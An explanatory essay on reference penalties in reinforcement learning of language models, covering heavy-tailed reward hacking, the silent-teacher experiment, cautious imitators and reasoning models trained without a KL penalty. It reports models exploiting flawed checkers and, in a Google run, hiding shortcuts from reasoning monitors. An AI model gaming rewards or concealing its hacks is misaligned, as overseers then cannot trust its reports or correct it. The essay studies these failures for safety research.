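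A proof that such policies exist also doesn't mean that training will find them. An output the reference produces once in 100 million attempts will probably never turn up in a run that samples a few million. Kwa and colleagues expect the reward and the divergence to grow together under an ordinary penalty, which may improve the true reward. They are more worried about methods that cap the divergence or steer it towards a target. A policy that has reached the cap can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

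Designers can prevent the problem by capping the proxy reward, but the cap can itself be a mistake. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models still looked roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes the extreme ones matter far more. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on these rewards and checked the results with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed while the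 proxy reward kept climbing.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities instead of its logarithm. The version of order 2, which is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

For the policy in the table, the rare outputs contribute p²/q to the sum. With the 1/t² tail, this equals 100 for every t, so the penalty stays at about log 101, or 4.6 nats. The general guarantee covers somewhat lighter tails than this one, such as exp(−√t), and limits how much proxy reward any policy can gain while its divergence stays within a given limit. In the experiments with penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's scores rose and leveled off without collapsing. Part of the improvement may simply come from stronger regularization,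 since the experiments used the same penalty weight throughout and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence.

They also trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses directly, without altering the scores. Heavier tails appeared under the KL penalty and shrank under the Rényi penalties. So a reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may have heavier tails once a policy exploits it.

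### Close to the imitation model, far from the person

All of this would apply even if the reference were a perfect copy of a sensible person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where the reference is only a model of such a person.

Training an imitation model minimizes the divergence of the demonstrator from the model. This heavily penalizes a model for failing to predict something the demonstrator does, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things the demonstrator never does. If the model gives a probability of 0.5% to an action the demonstrator never takes, this divergence is only 0.005 nats, so the model still does very well on its training objective.

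The KL penalty then measures the divergence of the new policy from the model. A policy that takes the forbidden action 0.5% of the time, as the model does, has a penalty of zero, and one that takes it 2% of the time has a penalty of 0.013 nats. Both policies have infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator, who never takes the action. Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to the model and still be far from each other.

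Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal model can't stop giving probability to such actions in new situations, at least for simple behaviour. Their ideal imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes's rule as it observes the demonstrator.

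Any program that predicts the demonstrator well can be given an extra instruction to stop imitating and start maximizing the proxy reward if a certain event E ever happens. If the instruction adds Δ bits, this variant's prior weight is 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the data seen before then can't change the ratio between their weights. Every program the imitator considers has such a variant, so when E first happens, the programs that switch to maximizing the reward have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

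A policy that makes the same switch diverges from the imitator by at most Δ × log 2, or about 0.69Δ nats, over everything it does from then on. If the addition takes 30 bits, the total is at most about 21 nats, whether the policy goes on to take a hundred actions or a billion. The policy can also imitate the reference perfectly until E occurs, so that all of its allowed divergence is still available at that point.

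The length Δ must cover a description of the event, the reward function and the policy's target reward, plus a fixed amount for the search procedure. A reward function such as "add up the rewards you receive" is very short. The bound doesn't depend on the demonstrator's moral character.

More data helps only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and it does so very slowly. For example, the billionth time step is a new event that takes very few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a similar problem in practice with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

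Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one policy into the other, is worse than KL divergence at excluding absurd policies. If the limit is 1%, a policy can put 1% of its probability on an action that no person would ever take, and the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward. This happens even if the reference is the demonstrator. A KL penalty would at least exclude such an action if the reference gave it zero probability.

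### The teacher who fell silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with no chat training. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a 256-token conversation with a teacher. It also served as the reference for a second policy, which wrote the teacher's side. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score was the teacher's reward. A cheerful student is a plausible sign of good teaching, but nobody would want a teacher to maximize only cheerfulness.

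A constant KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the policy found a strategy with a high reward, the penalty no longer made any difference, and a penalty large enough to prevent this also prevented the policy from learning anything. The researchers therefore gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. At each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to spend, and the program blended the network's output with Mixtral's to spend that amount. The budget rose gradually from zero over the first half of training. The researchers trained three teachers with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

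With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. The classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which is worth 0.5. A delighted reply could earn up to 1, but many empty replies fit in the same space. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more of them. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not switch the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost all of the 10 nats to make them more likely, with moderate success.

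Most of the divergence from the reference came in the first few replies. A teacher is unlikely to begin with silence, but after a few blank replies a language model assigns a high probability to more of them, so the later ones added almost nothing. The policy in the theorem also diverges mainly when it switches behavior, and very little afterward.

GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually chose the less optimized teacher. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

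| Teachers compared | Judge found the less optimized teacher better | Judge found it more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat teachers | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The researchers then retrained the teachers on conversations twice as long with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Even so, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should measure divergence over a whole conversation, not per token.

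A budget of 10 nats roughly allows a behaviour that the reference would produce once in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. The researchers doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real teachers than from the reference, though nobody measured how far. Mixtral models text in general rather than teachers, and its training data may well include blank worksheets and badly formatted transcripts. Some of the silence could come from the reference accurately imitating that data.

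The experiment also leaves out two parts of the theorem. The teacher didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to earning a high reward. In the theorem, the absurd behaviour is simple because "maximize the reward" is a short instruction. The experiment still shows that an optimizer can find a simple, inhuman habit in a good language model and make it persist while diverging from that model by less than 20 nats.

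### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference, based on the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator acts on its own only to the extent that its plausible models of the demonstrator agree. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

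Suppose two models of a driver are plausible. One gives a 70% chance of braking, a 30% chance of steering left and a 0% chance of accelerating, and the other gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The pessimistic imitator brakes 50% of the time, steers left 30% of the time, never accelerates, and asks for help the other 20% of the time.

The imitator ranks models by posterior weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α includes more models, which makes the imitator safer and more likely to ask. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true model, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

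As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Each log-ratio in a policy's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as the corresponding log-ratio in its divergence from the demonstrator, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator must also be within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This closes the gap that the triangle inequality left open. A policy with a finite budget will never do something the demonstrator would never do, and nobody has to list those things in advance.

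The imitator asks for help less and less often. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that if you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the sum is finite. The total number of questions can still be unlimited. For example, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the bound and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

In the paper's toy example, an imitator learns to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, each of whom leaves if they find clear evidence that the recommendations don't match their tastes. There were about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations.

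The ideal version, which considers every program, can't run on any computer, and nobody knows a practical way to approximate it for language models. Designers could instead train several models and compare their predictions, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models may miss the same possibility. The true model's prior weight is also unknown, so designers have to guess how small α should be. If no one is available to answer, a policy tied to the imitator may have to refuse to act, because every action may have a probability of zero.

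Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, developed a related but more practical method. Their algorithm combines several generative models and either produces an output or abstains. The risk of a bad output is comparable to that of the safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. The models only have to be able to generate outputs and calculate their probabilities, but the safe ones must overlap in what they produce. The algorithm can't protect against a fault that all the models share. The researchers tried it on image generation.

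In a LessWrong thread with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that if a system can generalize from past rewards to a new situation, it can probably generalize its idea of normal behaviour too. A third thought that rewards generalize further, because one can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have tried the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues largely concede the objection. They expect their method to give decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible.

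### Making the agent afraid of novelty

A later proposal tries to avoid that limit by no longer requiring the agent to act like people in familiar situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that maximizes its expected reward nearly all the time. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a reward of −L is also possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects to risk far more than it could gain by trying anything new. Whenever its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person or another program.

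If L is 999, a 0.2% chance that the agent will receive −L forever is enough to trigger the handover. The proof uses the same fact about ideal predictors that weakens the KL penalty. They can't rule out that a simple new event will bring permanent disaster, just as they can't rule out that it will change the demonstrator's behavior. Ebtekar and Cohen use this uncertainty as a safeguard. If L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing policy brings about any event with a short description only after a mentor has done so.

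The required L doubles with each additional bit in the event's description, so covering events that take 30 bits to describe requires an L of at least about a billion times an unknown constant. The agent also hands over to mentors at random to learn from them, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step. In the long run it does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

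Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent isn't computable. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless new actions as well as harmful ones. It also won't achieve anything that counts as a simple new event and that no mentor can achieve. The approach requires that the mentors never cause a disaster themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without these constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

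### Are trained networks like the ideal predictor?

The practical importance of the theorem on new situations depends on whether neural networks predict somewhat like Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and Cohen cite studies from 2024 and 2025 suggesting that large networks favour simple explanations and may owe some of their success to this. They treat the connection as a possibility worth building on, not an established fact.

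The theorem requires more than a preference for simple explanations. The ideal imitator also gives every alternative some probability based on its length, including programs that behave like the demonstrator until some event and then change completely. A trained network has a single set of weights, and nothing guarantees that it reserves any particular probability for such a change. It may be far too confident in a new situation, which could put an absurd policy much further from the reference than the theorem says. It also can't give much probability to a clever plan that it is unable to work out. Cohen and colleagues accept that Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure, and they expect the theorem to become more relevant as models become more careful predictors that keep more possibilities open.

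Trained networks share one of the ideal imitator's weaknesses. A standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so every policy has a finite divergence from the model.

The two sets of experiments suggest that a reference trained on human text strongly discourages complicated nonsense but only weakly discourages simple bad habits. A policy that always produced the high-scoring string Kwa and colleagues found would diverge from the reference by about 1,340 nats, or 10 nats per token, which is nearly as much as for a string of random tokens. The silent teacher diverged by at most 20 nats over a whole conversation. The models and tasks were different, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Developers who rely on a KL budget could test for this weakness before training by calculating how many nats it would take to keep up silence, repetition or flattery for an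 entire conversation.

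## Reasoning models trained with little or no reference penalty

Developers often train reasoning models without a KL penalty. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. Most of its training problems come from mathematics and programming, where software can compare the final answer with the solution or run the code on tests. The reward is almost as exact as the result of a game of Go, but it doesn't depend on anything the model writes before the answer. Without a penalty, that text can drift away from human writing, so these models show some of what the penalty prevents.

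### Why developers dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and several universities, describes a training system that anyone can copy. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. The system raised a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's score from almost 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It leaves out the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that chatbot training is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, whereas a model that learns long reasoning can end up far from where it started, so the restriction isn't necessary.

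The exactness of the reward is a better argument for weakening or dropping the reference penalty than the distance a model moves, which doesn't show that the movement is safe. Chatbot developers keep the policy near the reference partly because a learned reward model is most reliable there, while a rule that compares two numbers works equally well on any answer. The DAPO team chose a rule over a reward model to avoid reward hacking, and rewrote questions so that every answer was a whole number, which leaves few ways for the rule to misjudge an answer.

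The total penalty also grows with the length of the answer. DAPO let answers run to about 16,000 tokens before deducting anything for length. If the policy diverges from its reference by 0.01 nats per token, the total over an answer that long is about 160 nats. A penalty weight of 0.01 would then subtract 1.6 points from the reward, most of the 2-point difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

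*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, calls dropping the penalty common practice. It says this allows less restricted updates without causing over-optimization or unstable training. Olmo's checkers covered more than mathematics, so the claim is broader than DAPO's. The developers of GLM-4.5, a Chinese open model, also dropped the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this choice to a wish to let models move further from their starting point.

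It is hard to say how much any of these models gained from weakening or removing the penalty. DAPO's breakdown of its 20-point improvement over a standard method covers five other modifications but not the removal of the penalty. The penalty didn't help, at least in Ackermann and colleagues' tests with a fixed rule.

Some teams kept the reference penalty, including the developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, who used it to keep training stable, according to Ackermann and colleagues. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), also kept the penalty but reset the reference whenever progress stalled. They did this because a model diverges further from a fixed reference as it improves, until the added penalty exceeds any further gain in reward. They also argued that teams that dropped the penalty had usually started from raw pretrained models, while their own model could already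 write coherent reasoning, which was worth preserving. Each reset weakens that protection, though, because it moves the reference closer to the current model.

### What still holds the model back

Removing the penalty leaves other restraints in place. In each round of training, PPO and its relatives, including DAPO, generate a batch of answers and then update the policy on it several times. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability outside a band around its value at the start of the round. In DAPO the band runs from 0.8 to 1.28 times that value. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times, which lets a token with a probability of 1% rise only to 1.2% in a round but has no effect on one at 90%. The model's answers to a question were becoming nearly identical, so the team raised the limit to let the probabilities of rare tokens increase more in each round.

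*The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls this an implicit KL leash and shows that, for small steps, clipping keeps the divergence in each round to the order of ε², where ε is how far the band extends on either side. If tokens that make up half the total probability become 20% more likely and the rest become 20% less likely, the divergence is about 0.02 nats per token.

Like a quantilizer, clipping limits how much more often the policy may choose an action, but it measures the increase from the previous round instead of from human behaviour. Increases can therefore compound, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from human behaviour. A token that gains the full 28% every round is a thousand times as likely after 28 rounds.

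A second restraint is that reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own answers more common, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it on text somebody else wrote, which may be very unlike its own. *The Path Not Taken* cites Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) for the stronger claim that the final policy stays close to the starting model in KL divergence, even with no reference penalty.

The case of a reward that only marks answers right or wrong makes this plausible. Let C be the set of correct answers, and let π₀(C) be the probability that the starting model gives one. For any policy π that is always correct,

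$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid C)\big)+\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(C)}.$$

The first term is zero only when π keeps the starting model's correct answers in their original proportions. So the closest perfect policy is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which is exactly what an optimizer that only samples and filters would produce. If the starting model was right a quarter of the time, that policy is log 4, or 1.4 nats, away from it, however long the answers are.

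Real training filters less neatly, because when two answers earn the same reward, gradient steps favour the one that was already more common. This helps explain why DAPO's answers became so alike. Small shifts in wording also add up over thousands of tokens, which is probably why *DAPO* reports large departures from the starting model while other researchers describe the policy as close to it. Shenfeld and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on outside text, which can move a model much further for the same gain.

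A policy can stay close to the starting model and still be unsafe, as the silent teacher showed. If the starting model exploits a broken test in 5% of its attempts, a policy that always exploits it is only 3 nats away.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

The best-known example of drift is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a pretrained model with rewards for correct answers and a fixed format. Its mathematics improved greatly, but its reasoning mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese, and was often hard to read. Training did include a KL penalty, but according to DeepSeek's account in *Nature* (2025), its weight was 0.001 and the current policy replaced the reference every 400 steps. At that weight, one point of reward offsets 1,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty could do little to keep the text in one language.

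For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's accuracy, which DeepSeek accepted because people prefer readable text.

Mixing languages is odd, but it isn't reward hacking if people only want the right answer. It becomes a problem if someone has to check the reasoning, because the checker used in training doesn't reward readable reasoning. The language-consistency reward is closer to an enumerated constraint than to a plausibility critic, since it excludes one oddity and would give full marks to fluent nonsense in English. It also slightly lowers accuracy, which counts against the knowledge reading here. If single-language reasoning carried expertise that the checker lacked, we would expect accuracy to rise.

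Arun Jose measured the problem more widely in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). Many of the 14 models studied, but not the Claude models, wrote passages that neither people nor other language models could follow, then gave readable answers. Harder questions produced less legible reasoning. When one model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell sharply, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. But across repeated attempts at the same question, legibility and accuracy were unrelated. Illegible text may be partly useful and partly a by-product that nothing in training removes.

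In DAPO, some of the strangeness came from how the training loss was averaged. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The standard method averages the loss over the tokens of each answer and then over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. Bad patterns in long answers were therefore penalized only weakly. The team made two changes, neither of which refers to human writing. They gave every token equal weight, which made answer lengths grow more steadily and raised the exam score by one point. They also added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches a full point at 20,480.

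### When the checker is wrong

No checker is perfect, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) collects examples of failures from other studies, including test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests and language-model judges that accept strings of symbols. So whether training without a penalty leads to more hacking depends partly on what one counts as hacking.

Suppose that on some question the starting model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts (a hack) 5% of the time, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. The exponential formula multiplies the probabilities of the right answer and the hack by the same factor, because both earn the same reward. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reward of 1 for acceptance, the right answer reaches 61% and the hack 8%. As the weight falls towards zero, they approach 89% and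 11%. Hacks become about twice as common as at the start, but there are still eight right answers for each hack. At the optimum, the share of accepted answers that are hacks is the same as in the starting model, whatever the penalty weight.

Training doesn't usually reach that optimum. Li and colleagues trained a network small enough, at about 100,000 parameters, that they could calculate every probability exactly. It learned to multiply single digits, choosing among 100 possible two-digit answers to each of 64 questions. The checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer per question. In some runs each question had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, but the checker always had the same number of errors. Before reinforcement learning, the network was right 44% of the time, and the planted wrong answers made up about 13% of its accepted answers.

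| Questions sharing a wrong answer | Learning rate | KL penalty weight | Change in the hack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | None | −10 points |
| 1 | Standard | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | Three times as high | None | −10 points |
| 64 | Standard | None | +3 points (standard error 5) |
| 64 | Three times as high | None | +60 points |

The difference arises because the network uses the same parameters for every question. If "07" earns a reward on only one of the 64 questions, each failure on the other 63 makes it less likely everywhere, including on the one where it earns a reward. If it earns a reward on all 64, nothing makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the network, the number of questions sharing a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

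When each question had its own wrong answer, the KL penalty did harm, pulling the hack share back to its starting level and lowering accuracy from 98% to 82%. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty holds the model to its reference's mix of right answers and hacks, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise reach. As in the knowledge reading, the penalty's value depends on what the reference contains, which can be bad.

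The network is tiny, and the researchers planted the errors instead of letting it discover them, but the result may help explain why studies of real language models disagree. According to Li and colleagues, Zhang (2026) found that the wrong programs a trained model wrote were ones the starting model had already written, while Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning greatly amplified a hack that was barely present beforehand. The faults in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, whereas Khalifa and colleagues' models could edit the test file, a trick that works on any task. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this difference explains the conflicting findings, but they haven't tested that on those models.

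It also fits the collapse of Ackermann and colleagues' larger model when trained without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse. The tricks that won undeserved high scores from their language-model judge could work on almost any question. This collapse is the clearest evidence that dropping the penalty can be dangerous.

Ackermann and colleagues also describe a milder effect when a reliable rule assigns the reward. On a set of competition problems, a model trained without a penalty soon improved from 11.7% to 15.2% on the hardest fifth of questions, then slipped to 14.3% while it kept improving on the easiest. They call this a form of hacking, which stretches the term because overall accuracy still rose from 46.3% to 54.8%. They compared this run only with their gradient penalty, which reached 57.6% overall, so we don't know whether a KL penalty would have prevented the decline.

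Patching the checker, the obvious alternative to a penalty, means choosing which constraints to add, and Li and colleagues found that this choice affects accuracy. They planted both kinds of error in one checker and tried two patches that deleted the same number of errors. The first removed the wrong answer common to all questions, and the second removed all the separate ones. Accuracy ended at 98.7% with the first patch and 90.9% with the second, and the gap was 38 points at the higher learning rate. Counting errors would not have distinguished the two patches, and the checker's reward stayed above 97% in every case.

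### A penalty on how the reasoning looks

A developer worried about drifting reasoning might train a critic to penalize reasoning that looks wrong. Google accidentally did something similar. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning, and gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize a model's reasoning.

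Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details of the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

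These figures measure different things, and together they are more informative than the 61% alone. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while hacks with some mention fell by only about a tenth, from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half.

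Google also did a similar run in which the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. So the penalty, rather than training in general, probably made the model stop mentioning its hacks in the first run. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in 2025.

The odds that a hack was silent rose from 0.13 to 0.57, a factor of about 4.5. Under the exponential formula, a penalty on open hacks of only 1.5 times β would produce the same increase at the optimum. This penalty makes open hacking less likely but doesn't change the odds of hacking silently versus solving the problem honestly.

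Such a penalty can reduce hacking if the model has to write about a hack to carry it out. Some exploits are too complicated to find without written reasoning. But the model could clearly take some shortcuts without writing about them, since 11% were silent before the penalty had any effect. Models also differ in how well they control their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

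The critics in the earlier cases were safer in this respect because they judged the product itself, which contains flaws such as a robot's vibrating feet or a molecule's unstable ring. Their inputs still mattered, since a critic without forces or momentum missed the start of a fall. Written reasoning is less direct evidence, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Human-looking reasoning is useful evidence of a sensible solution only while training doesn't reward reasoning for looking human.

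A KL penalty on the reasoning can in principle create the same incentive, even though nobody intends it as a critic. A reference model trained on ordinary text rarely generates discussion of how to cheat a test. If openly discussing the cheat adds 50 nats more divergence than normal working does, a penalty weight of 0.02 lowers the reward by one point, which is as much as many checkers give for a correct answer. A model that can cheat without the discussion avoids that deduction. Applying the penalty only to the final answer would weaken this incentive. Dropping the penalty would also weaken it, but would risk the illegible text that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

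A reward for keeping to one language is less of a threat, because a model can describe a hack in English as easily as in a mixture of English and Chinese. The danger comes from criteria that penalize honest descriptions of bad behaviour. A developer who wants human-like solutions can avoid this danger by having the critic score only the finished proof or program, so that people can still use the reasoning to find out how the model got there.
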